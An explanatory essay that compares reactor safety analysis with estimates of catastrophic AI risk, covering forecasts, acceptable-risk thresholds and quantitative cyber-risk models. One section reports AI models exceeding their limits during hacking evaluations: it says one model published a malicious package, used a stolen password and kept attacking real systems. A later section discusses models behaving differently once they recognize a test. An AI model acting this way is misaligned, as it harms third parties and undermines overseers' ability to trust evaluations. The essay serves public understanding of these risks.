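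The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs LEAP, a panel that it surveys repeatedly. The panel's latest results on catastrophe, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, date from May and June 2026. Panelists considered an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years, and gave separate answers for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030.

Some of the forecasters are now AI systems. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research gave rise to the term "superforecaster".

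| Forecasters | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 (median) | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 (median) | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 (median) | AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% if progress is slow, 1% if rapid |
| LEAP experts, 2026 (median) | AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% if slow, 5% if rapid |
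| LEAP experts, 2026 (median) | AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% if slow, 10% if rapid |
| AI systems, 2026 | AI kills about a billion people by 2050 | Less than 5% |

Estimates depend heavily on how the question is worded. The experts in the MIT survey gave 21.5% for a period ending in 2030, while the LEAP experts gave at most 1%. Much of the gap presumably comes from the definition of "catastrophe", which for LEAP meant more than 800 million deaths. Organizers can also misread their own questions. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its first LEAP report after outside critics noticed that one question had asked panelists to predict how the panel would later judge AI progress, rather than to estimate how likely each kind of progress was.

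### Numbers without a model

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argued that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction from AI.

One way to estimate a probability is to count similar events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction from AI has happened. Forecasters have compared it with the extinction of animal species and with the industrial revolution, neither of which tells us much about whether people could lose control of a superhuman machine.

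A forecaster can also reason from a theory. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid wipe out civilization, but they can use physics and observations of thousands of small impacts to estimate how often large ones occur and how much dust they would raise. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress or of how governments will respond to it.

That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor called "feelings dressed up as numbers". After the AI experts in the 2022 tournament had spent months trying to persuade one another, a quarter of them put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

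The argument resembles the case against the Reactor Safety Study, but Narayanan and Kapoor built it from insurance, asteroids and geopolitics and did not mention reactors. It also hits AI estimates harder. Rasmussen's team had at least started from measured failure rates for pumps and valves. Most of the tournament's forecasters had no quantitative model of how AI might cause a catastrophe, so critics had no inputs to check. (Some people have since broken the risk into steps and multiplied.)

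Other critics objected mainly to how the public would understand the numbers. Gold (2026), a software engineer, complained in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that journalists will take "10%" from an alignment scientist as an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such events. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, wrote that the figure "sounds scientific" and lends authority to a wild claim. She then restated Hubinger's forecast as a chance of destruction "by 2030", when he had said within the next decade. Her version dropped a qualification, the same fault Kendall and Moglewer had found in the AEC's summaries in 1974.

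#### The forecasters' replies

Forecasters generally answer, as Apostolakis did for reactors, that a probability is a degree of belief. Stating it as a number lets other people see exactly where they disagree and check later who was right. The alternative is usually a phrase like "a serious risk", which could mean 1% or 50%.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples supports this reply. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI because her p(doom) was only 15%, which bewildered experts. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that people interpret the same number very differently, so the numbers are not worth the trouble. But if Khan had said only that she was an optimist, nobody would have known how much risk she had in mind.

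The reply works less well for policy. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a government that restricts people's freedom has to give reasons that people who disagree can examine, and that a forecaster's belief is not such a reason. They did not object to people making forecasts or to companies using them. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* repeated the point and recommended building resilience through policies that limit the damage from many kinds of AI failure and do not depend on an estimate of the chance of doom.

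The 2024 essay said that restricting AI development was likely to increase the risk of extinction. One reader asked in the comments what justified such confidence in that forecast. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can know which policies would raise it.

#### Could anyone detect an exaggerated forecast?

Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that a forecaster who always exaggerates small risks can still have an excellent record. They imagined two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability below 1%. They calculated that reliably showing that this forecaster scores worse would take on the order of 100 million forecasts under the logarithmic rule, a standard way of scoring forecasts, and about a trillion under another common rule.

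Those totals are so large partly because they gave the two forecasters different questions, so luck in which questions each received outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, we calculate that about 100,000 are enough under the logarithmic rule. If all the questions concern events with a true probability below 1%, roughly 1,000 are enough. Contests could therefore detect exaggeration in principle, but only by asking a great many questions about rare events, which few do. A forecaster who does well on rare earthquakes and bank failures may still be wrong about AI.

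They suspected that the logarithmic rule pushes estimates up, because a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. But they acknowledged in a footnote that the rule rewards forecasters for reporting the average of the values they consider possible. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10% should therefore report about 5%. That is the right figure for a bet, though it looks inflated beside 0.01%. The same gap between a typical value and an average caused trouble over the control rods. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates warned that "means are misleading" for AI too, and preferred to show the whole distribution.

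### Short-term scores

Forecasters cannot show how they reached their estimates, so they often point to their track records. In the summer of 2026 the forecasting website Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters with AI systems. The professionals beat a team of the ten best systems by only 0.26 points per question, too little to rule out luck, according to Wilson (2026) in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In August 2026 AI systems also held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest, according to de Neufville (2026) in *Tetlock Among the Machines*.

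These results give people some reason to take AI forecasters seriously on ordinary questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. The answers to these Metaculus questions are known within months, and similar questions come up often. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook uses AI systems to forecast the risk of a billion deaths by 2050, and a good record on car deliveries is little evidence that they can do this accurately.

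The 2022 tournament allows a more direct test, because 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on those questions and the probability they gave to a catastrophe by 2100. The most accurate forecasters disagree about as much as everyone else, so listening only to them would not settle the dispute.

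The results also weaken some advice from Narayanan and Kapoor, who had said that if people trusted any of the figures, they should trust the superforecasters over the AI experts, because specialists tend to forecast worse. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and the superforecasters did worse on AI. They gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the domain experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and the experts assigned 24.6%.

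Someone can underestimate how fast AI improves and still be right that people will keep control of it, so the superforecasters' 0.38% probability of extinction is not necessarily too low as well. They overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology in general.

Smaller disasters might provide better evidence. The median LEAP expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Harford pointed out that such losses are observable and may be evidence about larger ones. The NRC's precursor program used near misses in a similar way. But going from 50 deaths to 800 million requires extrapolating by a factor of 16 million, without the physics that guides such extrapolation for asteroids.

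### Who sets the acceptable level?

A government cannot use a probability to decide whether to act unless someone says how much risk is too much. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to state thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. Most that did so described dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon, and gave no probability of harm. That year, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI recommended that companies state how much risk was acceptable and use that figure to choose their capability thresholds, but base decisions mainly on the capabilities, because estimates of the risk were too unreliable.

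Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, objected to companies choosing the acceptable level of risk at all. Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, they argued directly from nuclear history. They relied on Chauncey Starr, the engineer who tried to infer acceptable risks from people's behaviour. Starr thought that technical experts in a democracy should only measure risk, and that a society where they also decide what risk to accept is showing signs of autocracy. Khlaaf and Myers West think AI companies and AI safety organizations have taken over both jobs.

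They found a sign of this in how AI companies use the term "safety case". Engineers traditionally use a safety case to argue that a system meets a target derived from a socially accepted level of risk. In Google DeepMind's framework, the safety case instead helped set the target. Other proposals included promises that models would not "cause large-scale catastrophe" without defining a catastrophe or stating a probability. By comparison, the strictest engineering standard they cite allows a safety function to fail at most once in 10,000 demands.

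Khlaaf and Myers West were mainly concerned with military AI. They argued that talk of an arms race with China and of speculative "existential" risks was helping companies supply the armed forces with systems that would fail ordinary safety standards. They have a good case that vague promises let a company judge its own compliance. Their argument about existential risk is less convincing as a general charge, because many people who put a high probability on catastrophe want much stricter limits on AI, including a halt to its development.

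Their account of nuclear history is also too flattering in describing American safety thresholds as largely the product of broad democratic deliberation. For years the AEC's engineers decided which accidents were "credible", and the NRC adopted its safety goals only in 1986, when about a hundred reactors were already running or nearly finished. Shrader-Frechette had also objected to Starr's own method.

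Nuclear thresholds are still useful for comparison. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death per 10,000 people a year. The NRC's goal for prompt deaths near a plant works out at one in 1.6 million. Converting the AI estimates to the same units, assuming that the risk is spread evenly over the years, gives:

| Estimate | One person's chance of death per year | Compared with Starr's limit | Compared with the NRC's goal |
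|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger: at least 10% in ten years | At least 1 in 100 | 100 times higher | 16,000 times higher |
| 2022 superforecasters: 0.38% by 2100 | About 1 in 20,000 | Half | Nearly 80 times higher |

Even if Hubinger's figure were 10,000 times too high, the true risk would still exceed the NRC's goal. The superforecasters' median, which sceptics often prefer, is within Starr's limit but also exceeds the NRC's goal by a wide margin. A government that adopted the NRC's goal for AI could therefore reach the same decision whichever forecast it believed, while one that adopted Starr's limit would have to choose between the forecasts. Someone might reasonably accept more risk from AI than from a reactor because the benefits could be larger, but that is a value judgment that forecasters cannot make for the public.

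### A test that reached the internet

A recent case in AI illustrates the complaint that analysts leave out human and organizational failure. Companies test how well a new model can hack by having it search for secret information on a simulated network. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that three of its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organizations during such tests.

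An outside firm, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, they did, and neither company noticed. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used a password taken from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the affected organizations, and neither had detected anything.

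These were latent errors of the kind the Idaho researchers found in most reactor incidents. Anthropic listed several checks that could have caught the problem, such as testing every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs during the tests. The company found the first three incidents only because OpenAI had just disclosed a break-out by its own models. Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, from January, which it reported in September after widening the search to 481 million records of model activity.

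The protections also failed together. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to see what the models could do. That was reasonable only if the test was sealed off, and the open connection meant it wasn't. An analyst who had multiplied the chance of a dangerous action by the chance of a leak, as if the two were independent, would have greatly underestimated the risk. The first search found six such runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but that isn't a useful rate because four of the six attacked the same company and all six used test environments from the same supplier.

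In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to a "harness and operational failure", meaning a fault in the test's set-up, than to a failure of alignment, because the models had been following false information. By September, its researchers had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer evidence that the systems were real, and the model usually went on attacking unless the evidence was unambiguous. They concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that tests before its release had given no warning of misconduct this serious. Anthropic's explanation had moved from the organization to the model, the reverse of what happened after Three Mile Island, when blame shifted from the operators to the organizations around them.

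Both explanations are partly right. The company believes nothing would have happened if the tests had been sealed off as intended. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorized actions there too.

Analysts of AI have one advantage over analysts of reactor crews, because they can put the same model in the same situation many times. In Anthropic's reconstruction, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted this way only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so their behavior may not show what they would do in a real one. Simulator studies of reactor crews have the same problem, since the crews know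 that no real core will melt.

None of this helps much in judging whether the chance of extinction is nearer 1% or 10%. People who give a single overall figure have in principle allowed for careless suppliers and unread logs, which a reactor PRA may leave out. But nobody else can tell how much they allowed for these problems, or whether they considered them, whereas a critic can see what a PRA omits by reading its fault and event trees.

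### Low estimates from sponsors, high estimates from critics

The two disputes differ mainly in who supplies the numbers. Reactor estimates were low and came from the technology's sponsors: the AEC, the utilities and manufacturers such as Westinghouse. Critics said the true risk was higher or unknown. Many of the best-known AI estimates are high and come from people warning of the danger, so the critics in this dispute are sceptics who call the estimates inflated.

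Narayanan and Kapoor gave three reasons to expect estimates of the risk to be too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it, and a high p(doom) has become a way for AI safety researchers to show commitment. These biases are plausible, but they do not show how large the error is, or that it outweighs pressure in the other direction. An employee of an AI company, for example, may have financial reasons to think its product is safe.

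Hubinger warns about a technology that his own employer builds. If a Westinghouse engineer had announced a 10% chance that the AP1000 would kill everyone, the public would have taken it as a damaging admission. Some people take AI companies' warnings that way. Others take them as advertising for how powerful the product is, and Harford notes that predictions are a good way to attract attention, which AI companies are certainly getting. The estimate could be right or wrong under either interpretation.

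A small doubt about the model can also raise a low estimate many times over, but only a very large doubt can make a high estimate small. In the earlier reactor example, a 1% doubt raised an estimate of one in a million elevenfold. Suppose instead that an argument for a 20% risk has an even chance of being worthless, and that the risk is negligible if it is. The estimate falls only to 10%. A sceptic who wants a small estimate therefore has to show that the argument for the high figure is almost certainly wrong, not just that the figure is a guess.

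Downer and Ramana argued that nobody can know a reactor's accident rate, so officials should not rely on assurances that it is low. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that nobody can know the chance of extinction from AI, so governments should not restrict AI because of claims that it is high. Both pairs distrust the estimates, but they put the burden of proof on different people. Better forecasts would not settle who should bear it. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on those who want to limit other people's freedom. Shrader-Frechette would have put it on those who impose a risk on others without their consent, which in this case means the AI companies.

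Events may not settle whether the forecasts were right either. Even if Hubinger's figure is exactly right, there is a 90% chance that the catastrophe he forecast will not have happened by 2036, and many people will then think he was wrong.

### The case for making developers calculate

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for safer AI, told The Guardian that companies building superhuman AI should have to calculate the probability of losing control of it (*AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, 2025). "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'", he said. His own calculation gave a 90% probability that highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat.

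Tegmark also took his model from nuclear history, but from the bomb rather than reactors. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Arthur Compton is said to have approved the test because the odds were low enough. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Tegmark and three of his students therefore named the probability that a powerful AI escapes human control the "Compton constant". They also asked how often the danger would recur. If each new system independently had a 1% chance of escaping, 20 systems would have an 18% chance of at least one escape.

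Arthur Compton's estimate of the odds that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere is a weak precedent for estimating the probability of AI catastrophe. Tegmark and his students called the story apocryphal and gave the odds as less than 3 in 100,000, while the Guardian gave them as slightly less than one in three million, about 90 times lower. The physicists were also calculating how heat spreads through air, which is much more like predicting an asteroid impact than predicting whether people will keep control of a machine more capable than they are.

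Tegmark thought that if several companies reached similar figures, their agreement would create the "political will" for international safety rules. He hopes a number will alarm governments, whereas the AEC's general manager had hoped one would reassure the public. Agreement between companies would be weak evidence if they all used the same assumptions, as the seven engineers who misjudged the embankment may have done. The stronger argument for his proposal is that companies would have to publish assumptions that outsiders could challenge.

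Critics who refuse to give a probability of AI catastrophe still make a judgment about how likely it is. Narayanan and Kapoor said that Khan's 15% estimate was about a thousand times higher than anything they would call optimistic, which puts their dividing line at about 0.015%. They also told governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which makes sense only if the restrictions would do more harm than good. That depends partly on how much risk the restrictions would remove.

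Suppose a restriction on AI would cost the world $1 trillion, a catastrophe would kill 800 million people, and each death is valued as a $6 million loss, the figure Wheatley and his colleagues used for nuclear accidents. The restriction would be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than one in 4,800, or about 0.02 percentage points. A government that rejects the restriction is acting as if the reduction would be smaller, unless it objects altogether to weighing costs and benefits this way.

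Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the trillion-dollar restriction, partly because almost any made-up probability will justify almost any policy when the possible loss is so large. They compared this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance that God exists makes it rational to believe. The mathematician Timothy Gowers used a mild version of the reasoning in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (October 2026) to explain why he had agreed to advise a new institute for mathematicians working on AI safety. He wrote that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. He added that even if he was 1,000 times too optimistic, the number would still be 8,000, which could easily justify a small institute. An error that large would overturn the case for the trillion-dollar restriction.

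Both calculations require an estimate of how much a policy would change the risk, which p(doom) does not provide. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids if nobody intervenes, then ask how much a defence would reduce it. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as a normal part of selling them. The LEAP panel came closest to estimating a policy's effect when it compared slow and rapid AI progress, but it did not compare the effects of particular laws.

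## Do the reactor analysts' remedies work for AI?

Since 2025 a few researchers have built estimates of AI risk from parts, as Rasmussen's team did for reactors, to give critics of AI forecasts something to inspect. The most detailed work covers cyberattacks, for which at least some records exist.

### A reactor method in a spreadsheet

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, turned PRA into a workbook that AI companies, outside evaluators or regulators can fill in. They thought fault trees alone would be insufficient, because modern AI systems are hard to break into components with known failure rates. So they divided up the ways a system could cause harm instead of the system itself.

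The assessor starts with a description of the system, any test results, and a list of hazards under four headings: the system's capabilities, its knowledge, its access, and the parts of society it could harm. For each item, the assessor asks what could go wrong if that feature were as strong as it could plausibly be and everything else stayed the same. The assessor has to consider harm from success as well as from failure, since an AI system can do damage by being good at something nobody wanted it to do.

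The assessor then describes each danger as a chain of steps from the system to the harm, and estimates the probability of each step given the ones before it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone will seriously try to misuse the system in a certain way this year. Testers got past its safety filter 30% of the time, and the assessor thinks 1 in 100 such bypasses would lead to serious harm. The probability of the whole chain is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.01, or 3 in 10,000.

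To avoid false precision, the assessor records only a band. Likelihood has nine bands, the lowest for odds below one in a trillion, and severity has six levels, the highest for a global catastrophe. A table converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. If team members still disagree after comparing their reasons, they use the highest estimate. The final report card gives the highest risk level for each group of hazards and for the whole system.

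Reactor analysts add up the probabilities of their accident sequences. Reporting only the highest one can make the total risk look much lower than it is. If a system has 40 independent scenarios, each with a one in 1,000 chance, the chance that at least one happens is about 4%, but the report card would show only the level for one in 1,000. A second output counts the scenarios in each band, so a careful reader could notice that the total risk is higher.

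The fixed top level of severity does avoid another problem, that of infinite risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that the severity of an existential catastrophe appears to be infinite. If it is, multiplying it by even a negligible probability gives an infinite risk, and the formula can no longer rank one danger above another. But eight billion deaths is a finite number, so the problem arises only for people who place unlimited value on humanity's future.

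When Wisakanto and her colleagues published the framework, the workbook was in early user testing and they were still planning full case studies.

### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, went further and estimated losses in dollars. Their project, led by the AI risk group SaferAI, covers nine kinds of attack, from amateurs' phishing emails to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies four factors. The figures here are illustrative:

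| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups making this kind of attack | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 8% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $50 million | $144 million |

The team first estimated the factors for attackers without useful AI, using police, government and industry data, and an expert checked each model. They calculated the chance of success by breaking each attack into steps and multiplying together the probabilities of each step given the one before it.

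They then asked how the factors would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve particular tasks from two benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. Nine cybersecurity experts answered for one risk model, which covered ransomware attacks on small businesses. Each gave 50 estimates with ranges, discussed them with the others and then gave a second set. For the other eight models, the team got estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI system it told to play five different experts. A computer then drew values from the ranges many times to show how widely the total might vary.

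The best AI systems of autumn 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine models and lowered it in the other two, which covered state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts had said that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but Murray and colleagues found that the decreases also came from how the experts gave their estimates. Their ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline, which left out some of the rare, very large losses. If most attacks cost $100,000 but one in 20 costs $10 million, the average is about $600,000. An estimator who overlooks the large losses lowers the average to $100,000 without changing the cost of a typical attack.

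For the ransomware model that both groups estimated, the simulated experts gave probabilities within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Three of the four factors multiplied to get the total risk are quantities, so halving each of them would cut the total to an eighth. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts'. Murray and colleagues advised against using the exact numbers for decisions.

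In 2026 some of the people who had built these methods published a list of weaknesses in these methods in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). The paper drew on a workshop of 22 experts, and its co-authors included Murray and Wisakanto. It also described Jackson's alternative, a network of linked probabilities for judging whether a cyber threat has crossed a threshold that should trigger action. The network includes defenders' countermeasures, but in its standard form it cannot represent attackers and defenders responding to each other in turn.

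### What the EU asks for and what companies state

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) calls for developers to provide estimates of this kind. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the drafting of its safety and security chapter. According to their statement in *AI Act Documents*, the code is voluntary, and the chapter gives developers of the most advanced models one way to meet their duties under the AI Act.

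AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that developers must describe the pathways by which a model could cause large-scale harm. They must then estimate "the probability and severity of harm", but may use numbers, bands or words, so a company could apparently comply by calling a catastrophe "unlikely". The code also calls for "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues point out that it does not define these methods, and they found no consensus on what they are.

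Companies' own safety frameworks mostly give no probability of harm and usually work by if-then rules. Murray and colleagues describe these rules as triggering extra safeguards when a model scores high enough on a test of some dangerous ability. A company that follows such rules without estimating the risk cannot show how much the safeguards reduce it. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues still found undefined phrases in these frameworks, such as "meaningful uplift", which refers to a model giving an attacker substantial help.

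METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that two companies, xAI and Magic, rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, unlike most others. A score of 60% on a hacking test does not give the probability of anything happening outside the test. Companies can reasonably decline to publish probabilities, since the NRC had to disown an estimate that its own analysts had stated too confidently, but they should still explain why they think a risk is low.

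### Four remedies from reactor safety

#### Failure-rate data

Utilities can test the same kind of pump for decades, but AI companies replace their leading models within months. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% by autumn 2025. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as open questions how to keep tests valid while the systems change so quickly and how much to rely on the results when making decisions about risk.

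Murray and colleagues partly addressed this problem by tying their estimates to test tasks instead of particular models. When a company releases a new model, an analyst can find the hardest task it solves and look up the matching estimate. This works less well if models master the tasks in different orders. Neither benchmark measures how well a model deceives people, which matters for phishing, and once a model solves every task, the benchmarks can't measure further gains in ability.

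Data on the model itself may be easier to get than data on a pump. Testers might be able to run a model 3,000 times in a day. If it never fails, they can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 runs under those conditions.

Data on everything around the model are scarcer. Attackers rarely publicize their failures, victims often keep quiet, and databases of software flaws do not usually record whether AI helped find them. Jackson and colleagues expect the problem to get worse because, as more attackers use AI, there will be fewer recent attacks without it to use as a baseline.

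#### Shared failures

Reactor analysts estimate how often backup equipment fails together by pooling records from many plants. Jackson and colleagues report that most AI risk models assume their inputs are independent, although an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. Correcting this takes many more estimates, since ten inputs have 45 pairs that might be related. Murray and colleagues partly addressed this by making every step depend on the same AI's ability.

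Copies of one AI model share far more of their flaws than two generators do. Suppose a company uses two AI systems to screen requests, and each misses 1% of the dangerous ones. If they fail independently, one dangerous request in 10,000 gets past both. If they share half their failures, about one in 200 does, and if they are identical copies that always respond alike, one in 100 does. The company could measure the overlap by giving both systems the same test requests, which is easier than waiting for two generators to fail together. But the overlap may be different for requests that somebody has designed to get past the systems.

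The same flaw can also appear in many places at once. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of hospitals that adopt similar diagnostic systems and therefore all misdiagnose the same group of patients. They consider the lack of methods for modelling such correlated failures across AI systems a crucial gap in current practice, including their own.

#### Expert judgment

Roger Cooke's method of weighting experts requires questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. Murray and colleagues had no such answers, so they checked whether experts who disagreed with the group at least gave wider ranges. The correlation between disagreement and range width varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some adjusted for disagreement much better than others. This check can't show whether the group was right. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was a third of the figure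 for attackers without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

AI researchers can create some of the missing answers. In an "uplift study", they give some novices access to a model and measure how much better those novices do at a task than novices without it. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the results with a risk model's estimates. An analyst could go further by asking experts to predict the results, which would arrive within months, and then giving more weight to the experts who predicted well.

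But an uplift study cannot measure how many criminals will try or how much damage they will do, and Murray's experts disagreed most about quantities like these. Researchers also cannot recruit a state's best spies for an experiment.

Simulated experts are quick and cheap, but Jackson and colleagues warn that using them is circular, because an AI system then assesses the danger of systems like itself. Since one system simulates all five experts, they will probably all make the same errors about AI.

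#### Peer review

Lewis's group had the figures from the Rasmussen team's study, so it could redo the calculation and show that the team was wrong about groundwater. Reviewers of AI systems often cannot see the details of how a company built or trained its model. Jackson and colleagues recommend publishing the general structure of a risk model but showing the detailed scenarios and figures only to trusted bodies, since the details could help attackers. They also think companies need some legal protection if they are to disclose a danger before they have fixed it.

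SaferAI's work shows that a fairly open review is possible, at least for an organisation with no product to protect. SaferAI published one of its baseline models in full. Vicki Bier, who had analysed why people resist reactor PRA, was among the advisers and reviewers for its general method, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025).

The EU's code requires independent outsiders to evaluate models. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, a company is exempt if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. Testing a model is only part of reviewing a risk estimate. A reviewer also needs to know which scenarios the company rejected and where it got its probabilities.

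### Two problems that reactors did not pose

An AI system might behave better during a test if it can tell the test from real use, and participants in Jackson's workshop worried about this. At a reactor, the crew could do the same, but pumps and other equipment could not.

If a model can recognize tests, more clean runs provide little reassurance. Suppose testers have shown that a model misbehaves less than once in 1,000 test runs, but think there is a 5% chance that it recognizes the tests and would misbehave in one real case out of 10. That possibility alone adds 0.05 × 0.1, or 5 in 1,000, to the estimated rate of misbehavior in real use. Another million runs of the same kind would not reduce it. The testers would need different evidence, such as results from tests that the model cannot distinguish from real use or an examination of its internal workings.

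The second problem is that attackers learn. Rasmussen's team could leave sabotage out of its totals, but an analyst of AI misuse has to count deliberate attacks. If a safety filter stops 70% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 97% chance of getting through at least once.

Attackers also switch methods when defenders make one harder. Suppose a reactor has two accident sequences, which damage the core 10 times and 8 times in a million years. A repair that prevents 90% of the first kind of accident cuts the total from 18 to 9. Now suppose an attacker can choose between two methods, one with a 10% chance of success and the other with 8%. If defenders cut the first to 1%, the attacker switches to the second, and the chance of success falls only to 8%.

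Defenders adapt too, although Murray and colleagues did not model this in as much detail. Most AI risk models describe a single moment, and Jackson and colleagues recommend revising them whenever something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system. They doubt that the field has enough people and money to keep up.

### Is the breakdown useful if the total is wrong?

The builders of these models defend them much as the NRC defended PRA in 1979, arguing that even if nobody should trust the total, breaking a risk into parts shows what the analyst assumed and which parts matter most. In the illustrative attack model, a critic who doubts that AI would increase the number of attempts can lower it from 30 back to 20. The expected damage with AI then falls from $144 million to $96 million, and the two sides can see how much of their disagreement depends on that number.

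SaferAI's work provides some evidence that this helps. The experts disagreed mostly about the quantities, so researchers know where better data would be most useful. The breakdown also helped the team trace the odd result that AI made some attacks less damaging, which came partly from the simulated experts' narrow ranges. Nobody could have found that mistake from a bare claim that AI would reduce the damage from state espionage.

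There is much less evidence that the models can rank weak points. None of the four factors was consistently the main reason for the increase in damage. Gaining initial access to a network was among the steps where AI helped most in several models, but in others AI made that step less likely to succeed. These differences may be real, or they may come from the simulated experts.

Jackson and colleagues propose building several models with different assumptions and checking whether they agree on which safeguards work best, even if their totals differ. That would be a useful test, but models that rely on the same benchmarks and the same few experts could agree and all be wrong. As the paper acknowledges, a risk model that no one has checked against real outcomes "cannot be shown to be valid".

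Three Mile Island gave people reason to take the Reactor Safety Study's ranking of accidents seriously. Murray and colleagues had no comparable check on their own ranking. But cyberattacks are far more common than reactor accidents, so researchers could publish a ranking now and compare it with a year of actual attacks, if victims report enough about how the attackers got in.
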